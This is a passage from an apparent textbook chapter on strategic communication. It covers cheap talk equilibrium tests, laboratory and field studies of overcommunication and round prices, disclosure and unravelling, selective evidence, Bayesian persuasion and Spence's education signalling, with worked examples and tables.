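Lai and Lim had people play each game for 20 rounds, either with the refusal as a third message or with only "my type is s" and "my type is t" available. Participants played revealing equilibria more often when these passed the test than when they failed it, and senders departed from them in roughly the way the test predicts. In further sessions of 40 rounds, the messages began as meaningless symbols, and the experimenters added a third halfway through. By then, most groups had learned to reveal the state with the first two symbols. The new symbol disrupted fewer of these groups in the second game than in the first. The experiments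 support the test in games where it selects an equilibrium, but Lai and Lim deliberately used only such games.

In other games, including the one between the department and the minister, the test rejects every equilibrium. Suppose they are in the two-interval equilibrium and the department unexpectedly says that it needs more than £8 million. A minister who believes this will grant £10 million. A department that needs exactly £8 million wants £9 million, so it is indifferent between this grant and the usual £8 million. Only departments that need more than £8 million gain from the claim, so it is credible. The test rejects the babbling equilibrium in the same way, because a claim to need more than about £6.7 million would be credible there.

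Believing the new claim doesn't lead to a stable outcome either. Once departments that need more than £8 million say so, the message "more than £4 million" comes only from those that need between £4 million and £8 million, and the minister should cut their grant to £6 million. A department that needs slightly less than £8 million will then claim to need more than £8 million. Farrell acknowledged that some games have no neologism-proof equilibrium, and Lai and Lim note that this is true of the standard Crawford and Sobel model with a uniform state. In such games, the receiver can't use the test to work out what to expect.

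### Other ways to choose an equilibrium

Matthew Rabin's 1990 approach avoids the problem by not requiring an equilibrium. As Lai and Lim describe it, Rabin combined an idea like Farrell's with *rationalizability*, the set of things players could do if they are rational and expect each other to be rational. This can allow a range of behaviour instead of a single protocol. For Lai and Lim's games, Rabin's approach selects the same outcomes as Farrell's.

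Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel proposed a weaker test in 2008 that considers only the sender in the lowest state. An equilibrium passes if this sender likes its outcome at least as much as having the receiver know the state. For b = 1/20, a sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.05, but a receiver who knew the state would choose 0, missing by 0.05. The table compares this with the three equilibria.

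| Equilibrium | Action the lowest sender gets | Distance from what it wants | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.5 | 0.45 | No |
| Two intervals | 0.2 | 0.15 | No |
| Three intervals | 0.067 | 0.017 | Yes |

Gordon and colleagues report that at least one equilibrium in the Crawford and Sobel model always passes this test, and that only the most informative equilibrium passes under a regularity condition that the uniform case satisfies. Any neologism-proof equilibrium also passes. The test avoids Farrell's problem by excluding claims like "more than £8 million" and allowing only an admission that the state is as low as possible, which a sender who wants higher actions has the least reason to fake.

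Gordon and colleagues reach the same equilibrium by assuming that both sides respect an order on the messages. The sender never uses a lower message for a higher state, and the receiver never responds to a higher message with a lower action. Suppose the sender always says "medium", and the receiver unexpectedly hears "low". The order forces the receiver to attribute "low" to the lowest state and choose 0. With b = 1/20, any sender whose state is below 0.2 would prefer this to the babbling action of 0.5, so babbling is no longer an equilibrium. If there are enough messages, and each side keeps discarding strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, only the most informative equilibrium remains. Players can also learn this equilibrium by repeatedly adopting their best response to the other side's last strategy. With three messages and b = 1/20, this process converges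 to boundaries at 2/15 and 7/15 from any ordered starting point.

This approach also predicts which messages the sender will use. A sender with an upward bias uses only the highest ones. On a scale from 1 to 10 with b = 1/20, the sender says only 8, 9 or 10. An 8 then means that the state is below 2/15, and the receiver should act on an estimate of 1/15. These predictions depend on the assumed order, which Gordon and colleagues defend as a way to represent the conventional meanings that people bring to a conversation. The sender's and receiver's interests don't require them to respect that order.

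### Senders who reveal more than predicted

Laboratory experiments support the model's main prediction but not the protocol it describes. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested a game with five states and five matching messages. The further the sender's preferences were from the receiver's, the less information got through, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. Average payoffs were also very close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But messages revealed more about the state than that equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than they would in equilibrium.

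Economists call this pattern *overcommunication*. *Cheap Talk Games* found it again among Taiwanese participants, and compared a five-state game with a simpler three-state version. Behaviour in the simpler version was closer to equilibrium, which suggests that some of the overcommunication comes from the difficulty of working out the best strategy.

The message format might also be responsible. In most of these experiments, the sender has to choose an exact value, although equilibrium requires only a vague category. A sender who wants to be vague has to pick numbers at random or hope that the receiver knows which number stands for the category. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) therefore compares senders who chose a number on a slider with senders who could type anything.

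Seventy-four people, mostly students, each played a fixed role as sender or receiver for 30 rounds with changing partners. The sender saw a target between −100 and 100, and the receiver then chose an action from the same range. Receivers earned more the closer the action was to the target. Senders earned more the closer it was to a point 80 above the target in the first 15 rounds and 40 above it in the last 15.

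These shifts are 0.4 and 0.2 of the range. Babbling is the only equilibrium for the larger shift, so receivers should always choose 0. For the smaller shift, the most informative equilibrium has one boundary at −80, and the receiver chooses −90 or 10. The table compares the results with what would have happened if everyone had played these equilibria.

| | Equilibrium | Number messages | Text messages |
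|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between target and action | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Average distance between target and action | 45.5 | 43.6 | 39.0 |

Minozzi and Woon expected free text to bring behaviour closer to equilibrium, but it had the opposite effect. Senders were free to be vague but rarely were. About 72% of the typed messages gave a precise target or suggested a precise action, 13% were vague, and 11% contained nothing relevant, such as a remark about rainy days. Only 4% gave an interval, the type of message used in the theory.

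Typed numbers were also more accurate. With the larger shift, when the target was 100 higher, the average number sent was 16 higher on the slider and 63 higher in text. With the smaller shift, it was 63 higher on the slider and 87 higher in text. Selection may explain part of this difference, because senders in the text condition could choose when to give a number. Text increased senders' earnings by about $1.16 with the larger shift, but had no clear effect on receivers' earnings.

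The experiment provides good evidence that number messages do not cause overcommunication, but weaker evidence on the effect of bias. In both conditions, actions were closer to targets when the shift was smaller. However, everyone played those rounds last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Many senders seem to add something to the true value. If a sender always adds 40, a receiver who knows this can subtract 40 and recover the true value exactly, unless the sum would exceed the top of the scale. A receiver who sorted this sender's claims into broad equilibrium categories would lose information. But the sender can gain by adding more, so a correction based on past behaviour may soon be out of date. In an earlier experiment, Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two senders with private preferences compete to influence one receiver.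 These senders also exaggerated consistently, and their exaggeration grew over time.

### Round prices on eBay

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually cannot see what the sender knows or what the receiver believes. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) used unusually detailed records from eBay's Best Offer feature, which lets buyers bargain over a listed price. They argue that a seller who asks for exactly $100, rather than a precise price close to it, tells buyers that they can get a discount. The price affects what a buyer pays, but its roundness is close to cheap talk because the seller can choose a precise price nearby.

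A seller might admit to a weak bargaining position to sell faster. If all sellers cared only about the price, they would all claim to be firm, and buyers would ignore the claim. But if some sellers are more eager than others, an eager seller may accept a lower price for a quicker sale while a patient one prefers to wait, so the two have reason to send different messages.

The main data cover 10.5 million listings of collectibles from 2012 and 2013, with asking prices between $50 and $550. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8–12% lower than those for items at nearby precise prices, but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Backus and colleagues estimate that for items listed at $100, the first offer was about $5 lower and arrived 11 days sooner, and the sale came about two weeks sooner.

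Sellers who chose round prices were indeed more eager. They were more likely to accept an offer of a given size and asked for less when they made a counter-offer. Buyers seemed to expect this. They opened round-price listings more often, even though these appeared in fewer search results, and at $100, $200 and $300 they were more likely to bargain than to pay the full price.

Round-price items might also have been worse in ways that buyers could see but the researchers could not. To test this, Backus and colleagues used British listings that were also visible to American buyers. British buyers saw a round price such as £100, but Americans saw it converted to dollars in the search results, where it was almost never round. Any flaw in the item should have put off both groups. Yet the round price lowered British offers by about £2 more than American offers at £100, and about £6 more at £200.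 These effects are smaller than the main estimates, so hidden differences between items may explain part of the original gap. But the comparison probably understates the effect of roundness, because Americans saw the price in pounds once they opened a listing.

No eBay rule gives round prices this meaning. Backus and colleagues suggest that roundness works as a convention because it is available wherever people bargain. They looked for it in about 36,000 house sales in Illinois, where homes listed at multiples of $50,000 sold for about 0.15% (some $600) less than other homes listed by the same agent. The difference was not statistically significant without the adjustment for agents. The housing data don't include unsold homes or selling times, so they cannot show whether sellers gained anything in return for the lower price.

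Backus and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that careless sellers pick round numbers and buyers take advantage of them. Experienced sellers also use round prices, and an 8–12% loss is far larger than the effects researchers usually attribute to inattention to digits. But when they tried to calculate how impatient a seller would have to be to find a round price worthwhile, the answer ranged from arbitrarily negative to arbitrarily positive, depending on assumptions about the seller's costs and other options. The records show that sellers face a trade-off between price and speed, but not that those who choose round prices are making the best choice for themselves.

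## Silence and selected evidence from a sender who cannot lie

A department whose requests are cheap talk can tell the minister only roughly how much it needs. It may be able to convey more if it has audited accounts to hand over. Such a message is *verifiable*, meaning the sender can withhold it but cannot fake it. Other examples are receipts, certificates, test results and film footage. The receiver can believe what a verifiable message states, but still has to ask why the sender showed this evidence and not something else, or showed nothing.

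### How silence gives the sender away

Suppose a seller knows what a product is worth, and buyers start out thinking that any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The seller can prove the exact value at no cost or say nothing. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth, so the seller wants that expectation to be as high as possible. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an argument that applies to this situation:

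1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 1/2, the average value.
2. Any seller whose product is worth more than 1/2 would then do better to prove it.
3. Silence would now come only from sellers whose products are worth less than 1/2, so buyers would pay these sellers 1/4.
4. Sellers whose products are worth between 1/4 and 1/2 would then prove it too, which would reduce the price after silence to 1/8.

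The same step applies at every lower price, until only the owner of a worthless product has no reason to speak. Economists call this *unravelling*. In equilibrium, buyers learn the value of every product, and they take silence to mean a value of 0. A buyer who made a face-value update would still expect a value of 1/2 after silence, because silence is consistent with every value.

The argument depends on what the sender can prove. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) shows that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome if the sender can prove any true fact, the sender always wants the receiver to take a higher action, and the receiver has diminishing marginal utility. If the sender has only coarser evidence, some information can stay hidden.

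In one of Wu's examples, half of the applicants to a firm are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. All of them prefer finance to accounting, and either job to none. The firm gains 1 from putting a skilled worker in the right job and loses 2 from any other appointment. Skilled applicants have a degree, but it doesn't show which skill they have. If an applicant shows only the degree, the firm would lose 1/2 on average from either appointment, so it hires nobody. If applicants only say which job they want, the firm also hires nobody, because unskilled applicants can say the same.

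The two messages work better together. In the best equilibrium, every analyst shows the degree and asks for the finance job. Accountants also show the degree, but ask for each job half the time. Two thirds of the degree holders who ask for finance are therefore analysts, so the firm breaks even on hiring them and hires half of them. It hires every degree holder who asks for accounting. Accountants value the finance job at 2 and the accounting job at 1, so they do equally well whichever they ask for. The degree separates skilled from unskilled applicants, and the job request, which is cheap talk, partly separates analysts from accountants.

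### When the sender may have nothing to show

Ronald Dye explained in 1985 why unravelling can stop early. A sender may have no evidence, and usually cannot prove that it has none. An informed sender then discloses evidence that is favourable enough and withholds the rest, as Kartik, Lee and Suen describe in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019).

Suppose only half of the sellers know what their product is worth. Let t be the value that buyers expect after silence. An informed seller will disclose any value above t and hide any value below it. Silence then comes from all of the uninformed sellers, whose products are worth 1/2 on average, and from informed sellers with values below t, whose products are worth t/2 on average. The buyers' expectation must match the average over both groups:

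t = (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × t × t/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × t)

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, about 0.414. Out of 1,000 sellers, 500 are uninformed, 207 know that their product is worth less than 0.414 and hide it, and 293 disclose. The 707 silent sellers have products worth 0.414 on average, so buyers pay the right price overall. They overpay every seller who is hiding something and, on average, underpay the uninformed sellers.

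If the probability that a seller has nothing to show is q instead of 1/2, the same calculation gives t = √q / (1 + √q).

| Probability that a seller has nothing to show | Value that buyers expect after silence | Share of silent sellers who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.487 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.414 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.240 | 68% |
| 1% | 0.091 | 90% |
| 0% | 0 | Full disclosure |

Even a 1% chance that a seller has no evidence lets informed sellers with values up to 0.091 benefit from staying silent. So before interpreting silence, a receiver needs to estimate how likely it is that the sender had evidence. A car dealer who doesn't mention a car's service history has almost certainly seen it, while a private seller who inherited the car may not have.

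Costs can also change what silence means. If proving the value costs 0.1 and every seller is informed, sellers with values below 0.2 stay silent and buyers pay them 0.1. A seller with a value of exactly 0.2 is indifferent, because disclosing would also leave them with 0.1 after paying for the proof. Hiding evidence can be costly too. Kartik and colleagues mention a $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report deaths, injuries and warranty claims. In the example where half of the sellers are informed, an expected penalty of 0.1 for hiding evidence would lower the disclosure threshold from 0.414 to 0.318. The expected value given silence would rise slightly, to 0.418, because fewer of the silent sellers would be hiding something.

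Kartik and colleagues find that whether a second sender leads the first to reveal more depends on the costs of disclosing and concealing evidence. In their model, each sender may have independent evidence about a state with two possible values, and benefits in proportion to the receiver's belief in one of them. If neither disclosure nor concealment is costly, each sender uses the same disclosure threshold as it would alone, even if the other sender wants the opposite. If concealment is costly, each sender discloses more when the other does. If disclosure is costly, each discloses less when the other discloses more, and the receiver can be worse off with two senders than with one.

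### Receivers who trust silence too much

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in the laboratory. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the receiver or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were more accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were higher. If unravelling were complete, senders would show every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 after silence.

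Senders showed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to guess, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender withheld a number, and their stated beliefs contained the same error as their guesses. Senders who withheld low numbers were therefore responding sensibly to the receivers they faced.

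A receiver should therefore not always assume the worst. Suppose all senders hide 1 and 2 and show everything else. The average number behind silence is then 1.5, so guessing 1 is too low, although guessing 2.5 is a bigger mistake. The correct guess depends on what senders do, and the equilibrium guess of 1 is correct only if all senders expect receivers to be fully sceptical.

A later experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, gave senders two attributes to disclose instead of one. Senders then revealed more unfavourable information, because they expected that showing only one attribute would make receivers suspicious about the other. Receivers should have asked why a sender would disclose one attribute and withhold the other, but they became no more sceptical.

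Field studies also suggest that silence is not fully revealing. Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings sold in the United States before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. Under the voluntary system, all of the low-fat dressings had labels and most of the fattier ones did not, as Dye's threshold would suggest. But the unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, and once all dressings had labels, the fattiest lost market share. Shoppers who had already assumed the worst about every unlabelled bottle would have had no reason to stop buying these dressings then. Some shoppers may not have thought about fat until every label listed it, so the result does not prove that they had misread the missing labels.

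Film studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012) compared such films with others in a sample of more than a thousand wide releases. The withheld films tended to be worse than average, but they earned up to about 30% more at the American box office than similar films that critics had reviewed before opening. Brown and colleagues infer that some filmgoers did not treat the lack of reviews as a bad sign. But studios may have withheld films that would have drawn audiences anyway. The comparison can correct for that only to the extent that the data record what made those films attractive.

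### Evidence picked from a larger pool

A sender can also mislead by choosing what to show. Suppose a good product passes each of several independent tests with probability 0.8, and a bad one with probability 0.5. If the seller ran one test and reports a pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which raises a buyer's probability that the product is good from 50% to 62%.

Now suppose the seller ran five tests and can show only one result. The seller will show a pass unless the product failed all five, so the likelihood ratio is

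(1 − 0.2⁵) / (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.99968 / 0.96875 ≈ 1.03

The probability that the product is good rises only from 50% to about 51%, although the buyer sees the same genuine test result. A buyer guessing whether the product is good is right 65% of the time if the seller runs one test, but only 52% of the time if the seller picks the best of five.

The next table gives likelihood ratios for larger numbers of passes. In the third column, the seller can show only the stated number of results. In the last column, the seller could have shown all five, so the buyer can conclude that the missing ones were failures.

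| Passes shown | Seller ran no other tests | Seller ran five tests and can show only this many | Seller ran five tests and can show all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 4.10 | 1.88 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 6.55 | 3.93 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 10.49 | 10.49 | 10.49 |

If a seller runs five tests and shows three passes, those passes count in favour of the product if there was room for only three results, but against it if there was room for all five. The buyer also needs to know how many tests the seller ran. If the seller is equally likely to have run one test or five, and can show only one result, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.23.

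Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer makes only true statements, each of which is evidence for the diamond, and leaves out any evidence against it. If the buyer updates on each statement at face value, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can make the buyer believe anything.

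Yudkowsky's simpler example is a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. Yudkowsky points out that the probability that the coin is biased towards heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which tosses to mention. Three possible protocols give the following results.

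| What the speaker does | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses these three tosses in advance and reports how they landed | 8 | 89% |
| Reports three heads chosen at random, if there are at least three | 1.42 | 59% |
| Reports every toss that landed heads | 1/16 | 6% |

The third speaker's report implies that the other seven tosses were tails. The lesson is the same as in the Monty Hall problem, which Yudkowsky also uses.

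A forum post called *Deception by cherry picking* gives a more extreme example. A coin that lands heads a third of the time will produce about 667 heads in 2,000 tosses, so a dishonest reporter can pick out 100 tosses of which 70 were heads. This sample is almost no evidence about which coin was tossed, because the reporter could have found one like it with either coin. A receiver who took it at face value would think it favoured the heads-biased coin by 2⁴⁰ to one, or about a trillion to one.

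The post suggests that the sample would be good evidence if it were easy to describe, such as 100 tosses in a row. The 2,000 tosses contain only 1,901 such blocks. Even if the reporter searched them all for the best one, the chance of finding a block with at least 70 heads would be less than one in six billion with the tails-biased coin, while the reporter would almost certainly find one with the heads-biased coin. A receiver who knows the reporter is dishonest can therefore still learn a great deal if the reporter had few samples to choose from.

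One remedy is to listen to somebody who wants the opposite. Yudkowsky notes that this is the theory behind most legal systems, since either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present each piece of evidence. When there are only two possibilities, he considers two opposed arguers almost as good as one curious inquirer. In the product example, suppose a rival can see the same five tests and show one failure if there is one. A buyer who hears from both sides will guess correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a buyer who hears only from the seller and 77% for one who sees all five results. The rival therefore restores about half of the accuracy the buyer lost through the seller's selection. If the two sides had room to show all of the results between them, they would restore all of it.

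Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Someone who already knows the evidence for their own side cannot assume that an opponent has left out more of it, so the opponent's facts count at their normal strength. A listener who is new to a subject and has heard only one side has much more reason to be careful. If that side's case is surprisingly weak, the listener should treat it as evidence *against* that side, since a motivated speaker would have used anything better.

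Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, compared two ways a sender can distort verifiable evidence, which they call selection and concealment. Selection is choosing favourable items from a larger pool, and concealment is showing fewer items than the sender could. Their results matched the theory's main qualitative predictions, and selection was often the more serious distortion. The table of test results helps to explain why. A receiver who knows that the sender had room for more evidence can treat each missing item as bad news, as in the unravelling argument. When the sender has left no room unused, the receiver can't draw that inference and can only discount the evidence shown.

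*Selective disclosure*, a related project by one of the same researchers (Ispano), studies the size of the pool separately from the number of items the sender can show. People in the sender's role selected imperfectly, sometimes withholding favourable evidence, so a receiver who assumes perfect selection may discount the evidence too much.

### Overlooking the evidence that is missing

Even a receiver who knows exactly how a source selects its evidence may fail to correct for it. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested this with a computer as the source, so participants did not have to guess anyone's motives. The computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants estimated their average. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the other numbers on the side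 they had guessed. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to make three.

In one task, the first number was 150, and participants who guessed "above 100" then saw 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, since the computer would otherwise have shown them. Numbers below 100 average 70, and counting each missing number as 70 lowers the estimate to 110.

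The median estimate was 120, compared with 110 in a control group where the computer displayed a 70 in place of each missing number. Enke measured the error on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the average of the visible numbers. Over eight tasks, the 74 participants who saw selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the 38 in the control group, depending on the statistical method. Their expected earnings from the estimates were €6.33, while the control group's were €10.32.

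Only about half of the participants who saw selected numbers answered consistently enough to reveal a stable method, but 87% of those either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them altogether. The errors were not due to poor arithmetic, since almost 80% answered correctly when Enke asked for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100 or all below it.

Enke ran further versions to test whether people struggle to correct for selection or never think of the missing numbers. In one version, the computer drew eight numbers and showed four at random, so there was no selection to correct for and participants only had to count each missing number as 100. They still made the same error to about the same extent. In two other versions, every missing number had to be 70 whenever the first number was above 100. The visible numbers were all 130 in one version and awkward ones such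 as 104 and 148 in the other. The awkward numbers increased the error by 0.2 to 0.3 on Enke's scale, although the correction was no harder. Apparently, people who were busy with the visible numbers had less attention left for the missing ones.

Enke added a hint to the instructions and the screen, telling participants to pay attention to the numbers the source did not show. With the hint, the median error fell from 0.50 to 0.10, and the average error from 0.50 to 0.30. This is good evidence that many people had not thought of the missing numbers, but some still ignored them with the hint on the screen.

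Feedback did not help in this experiment. Another 75 participants did six practice tasks and saw the true average and their earnings after each pair, but did no better on the main tasks. By contrast, Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting of silence specifically when they lacked repeated feedback. This may be because silence is the same message every time, so a receiver who sees enough results can learn what number the sender usually withholds without understanding why. Enke's participants saw different numbers in every task, and their three rounds of feedback showed them that they were wrong but not why, so they would have had to work out the rule for themselves to benefit.

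Selection can mislead people even when nobody chooses what to show them. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, studied an investment game in which players could learn from other people's results. A project that nobody invests in produces no result, so the visible results are better than average. Players neglected this and became too optimistic. Their over-optimism was greater when the other investors were more sophisticated, since those investors' choices left out more of the bad projects, and smaller when different people's information was more closely correlated.

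### A sender who commits to a protocol

So far, the sender has decided what to show after seeing the evidence. Some senders can instead publicly commit to a protocol beforehand. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so will convict if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must by law report all the results.

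Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and points to guilt with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this and correctly concludes that each of these 60 is guilty with probability 1/2. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor wants, so the judge convicts all 60.

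The prosecutor has doubled the conviction rate without deceiving anyone. The judge's posteriors still average to the prior, as they must: 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit to a protocol faces no other limit, because for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, there is a protocol that produces it. The prosecutor therefore does best to make the judge certain that the defendants who go free are innocent, and only just willing to convict the rest.

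The judge gains nothing from this investigation. A judge who acquitted everyone would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the investigation, the judge is right about the 30 who are guilty and the 40 innocent ones whom the investigation clears, which is again 70. "Guilty" has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so it is real evidence, but it moves the judge only to the point where convicting and acquitting are equally good. A judge who required a probability of 0.9 to convict would learn more, because the prosecutor would have to reduce false "guilty" results to 1 in 21 innocent defendants. The conviction rate would then fall to a third.

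This result requires commitment. If the prosecutor could privately change the report, they would always report "guilty" and the judge would ignore it. The prosecutor gains from having to admit when the evidence clears someone, because this makes the "guilty" reports credible.

A sender facing several receivers can do even more. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example in which a politician needs two of three voters to approve a proposal. One voter, equally likely to be any of the three, would gain 1.1, and the other two would each lose 1. Each voter expects to lose 0.3 on average, so all three would vote against the proposal. They would also reject it if they knew who would win, because the two losers would outvote the winner.

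The politician can instead commit to a study that identifies one of the two losers, chosen at random. The other two voters then each have a 1/2 chance of being the winner and expect to gain 0.05, so they approve. The proposal therefore passes whichever loser the study identifies, even though each voter expected to lose from it beforehand. The politician gets this result by choosing what the voters learn, even though those who approve update correctly and vote in their own interest given what they know.

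Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested how commitment affects communication by senders who can lie and by senders who cannot. An urn held two blue balls and one red ball. The receiver earned $2 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from it, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. In half of the treatments, the sender could say "red", "blue" or nothing, whatever the ball's colour. In the others, the sender could only name the true colour or stay silent.

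Senders first chose a protocol, which the receiver saw. The senders then learned the colour and could secretly change the message. The original protocol determined the message with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, and a higher probability meant a stronger commitment.

Theory predicts that commitment should make senders who can say anything more informative, and senders who can only tell the truth or stay silent less informative. Without commitment, the former convey nothing and the latter reveal everything through unravelling. With full commitment, both should convey the same intermediate amount. A sender who can say anything should call every red ball and half of the blue ones "red". A sender who can only tell the truth or stay silent should never announce a red ball, and should announce half of the blue ones. Silence then leaves the chance of red at 1/2, just enough for the receiver to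 guess red. It is therefore good news for the sender under this protocol, whereas in the unravelling argument the receiver treats it as the worst possible news.

In 2017, Fréchette and colleagues presented early results from 384 participants, who each played 25 rounds. The table shows the correlation between the colour of the ball and the receiver's guess over the last 15 rounds. The published figures may differ slightly.

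| Messages the sender could send | | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth or silence | Predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| | Observed | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Anything | Predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Observed | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Commitment moved the results in the predicted directions, but by much less than predicted. With full commitment, senders should have conveyed the same amount of information under both rules, but receivers guessed far more accurately when senders could not lie.

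Much of this gap came from the senders. When senders could fully commit but not lie, about half of their choices resembled the best protocol, hiding red balls and showing most blue ones. Another third did the reverse, showing red balls and hiding most blue ones. That would make sense for a sender without commitment, because the receiver treats their silence as bad news anyway. With commitment, showing red and hiding blue tells the receiver almost exactly what the ball is, so the sender gives up the advantage of choosing what silence means. Fréchette and colleagues call this error commitment blindness. It leads some senders to reveal too much when they cannot lie and too little when they can.

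Senders who could fully commit and say anything said "red" for 74% of red balls and 44% of blue ones. Since blue balls were twice as common, "red" was correct only about 46% of the time. A receiver who knew these averages should have guessed blue after hearing "red", so on average these senders exaggerated slightly too much to persuade a careful receiver.

Most receivers responded sensibly to how likely red was under the sender's protocol, but they also responded to the literal meaning of the message. When senders could say anything, receivers were 11 to 18 percentage points less likely to guess red after "blue" than after "red", even when the protocol, which they could see on the screen, made a red ball equally likely in both cases.

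## Messages that cost something to send

A job applicant's claim "I am a good worker" is cheap talk, and an applicant with no work history can't prove it. The applicant may still convince an employer by doing something that a poor worker would find too costly. Economists call this a *costly signal*. Its cost depends on the state, which here is the sender's type (good or poor worker).

### How a diploma can separate workers

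*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gave the standard example. Some workers have productivity 1 and the rest have productivity 2. Employers cannot tell them apart before hiring, so they pay each worker a wage equal to the productivity they expect from someone with that worker's education. An amount e of education costs a less productive worker e and a more productive worker e/2, counting time and effort as well as money. Education does not make anyone more productive in this example.

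Suppose employers believe that workers with at least e* of education have a productivity of 2 and that all others have a productivity of 1. Workers then have no reason to get any amount except 0 or e*. The less productive ones get none if

1 > 2 − e*

and the more productive ones get e* if

2 − e*/2 > 1

Both conditions hold if e* is between 1 and 2. For example, if e* is 1.2, a less productive worker would have 0.8 left after paying for the diploma, compared with 1 without it, while a more productive worker has 1.4 left. More productive workers get the diploma with probability 1 and less productive workers with probability 0, so the diploma proves that its holder is more productive. This is a *separating* equilibrium, and employers' later experience with the people they hire confirms their beliefs.

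The diploma is informative because its cost differs between more and less productive workers. If education cost everyone the same, any diploma worth getting for one type would be worth getting for the other. Even a difference in cost may not be enough. Spence supposes education comes only in amounts of 1 and 3 units. One unit costs too little to deter the less productive workers, and three units would cost the more productive ones 1.5 to gain a raise of 1.

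Studying is also harder for some workers than for others of the same type, which makes the diploma weaker evidence. Suppose a tenth of the less productive workers find studying as easy as the more productive ones do, and so also get the diploma. The likelihood ratio is then 10. If the two types are equally common, a diploma holder is more productive with probability 91%.

Since any level between 1 and 2 can separate the types, the same amount of education can mean different things in different markets, or for different groups in one market. Spence imagines men and women with identical abilities and education costs, where employers require 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women. After subtracting the cost of education, a more productive man is left with 1.45 and an equally productive woman with 1.05. Employers would take 1.5 units as a sign of high productivity in a man and low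 productivity in a woman. They never see evidence against this belief about women, because no woman has a reason to stop at 1.5.

### When everyone has the diploma

Suppose the two types are equally common and employers believe that anyone with less than e* of education is the less productive type, while someone with e* could be either. They pay 1 to workers below e* and 1.5 to workers with e*. If e* is below 1/2, both types get the diploma. The diploma's likelihood ratio is then 1, so employers learn nothing from it, but a worker who skipped it would lose more in pay than the education costs. Economists call this a *pooling* equilibrium. Spence concludes that a job requirement can persist even though it conveys no information.

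There is also a pooling equilibrium in which nobody gets any education. The table compares the three cases when the types are equally common.

| Equilibrium | Level employers look for | Who reaches it | Probability that a diploma holder is more productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | Between 1 and 2 | The more productive | 100% |
| Pooling with education | Below 1/2 | Everyone | 50% |
| Pooling without education | Above 1 | Nobody | Bayes' rule gives no answer |

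Separation can make everyone worse off. Without education, all workers would earn 1.5 here, while in a separating equilibrium the less productive get 1 and the more productive are left with less than 1.5. The more productive can benefit from separation if they are a minority. If they make up a quarter of workers, everyone would earn 1.25 without education, while a more productive worker is left with 1.4 in a separating equilibrium where e* is 1.2.

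### A message nobody was expected to send

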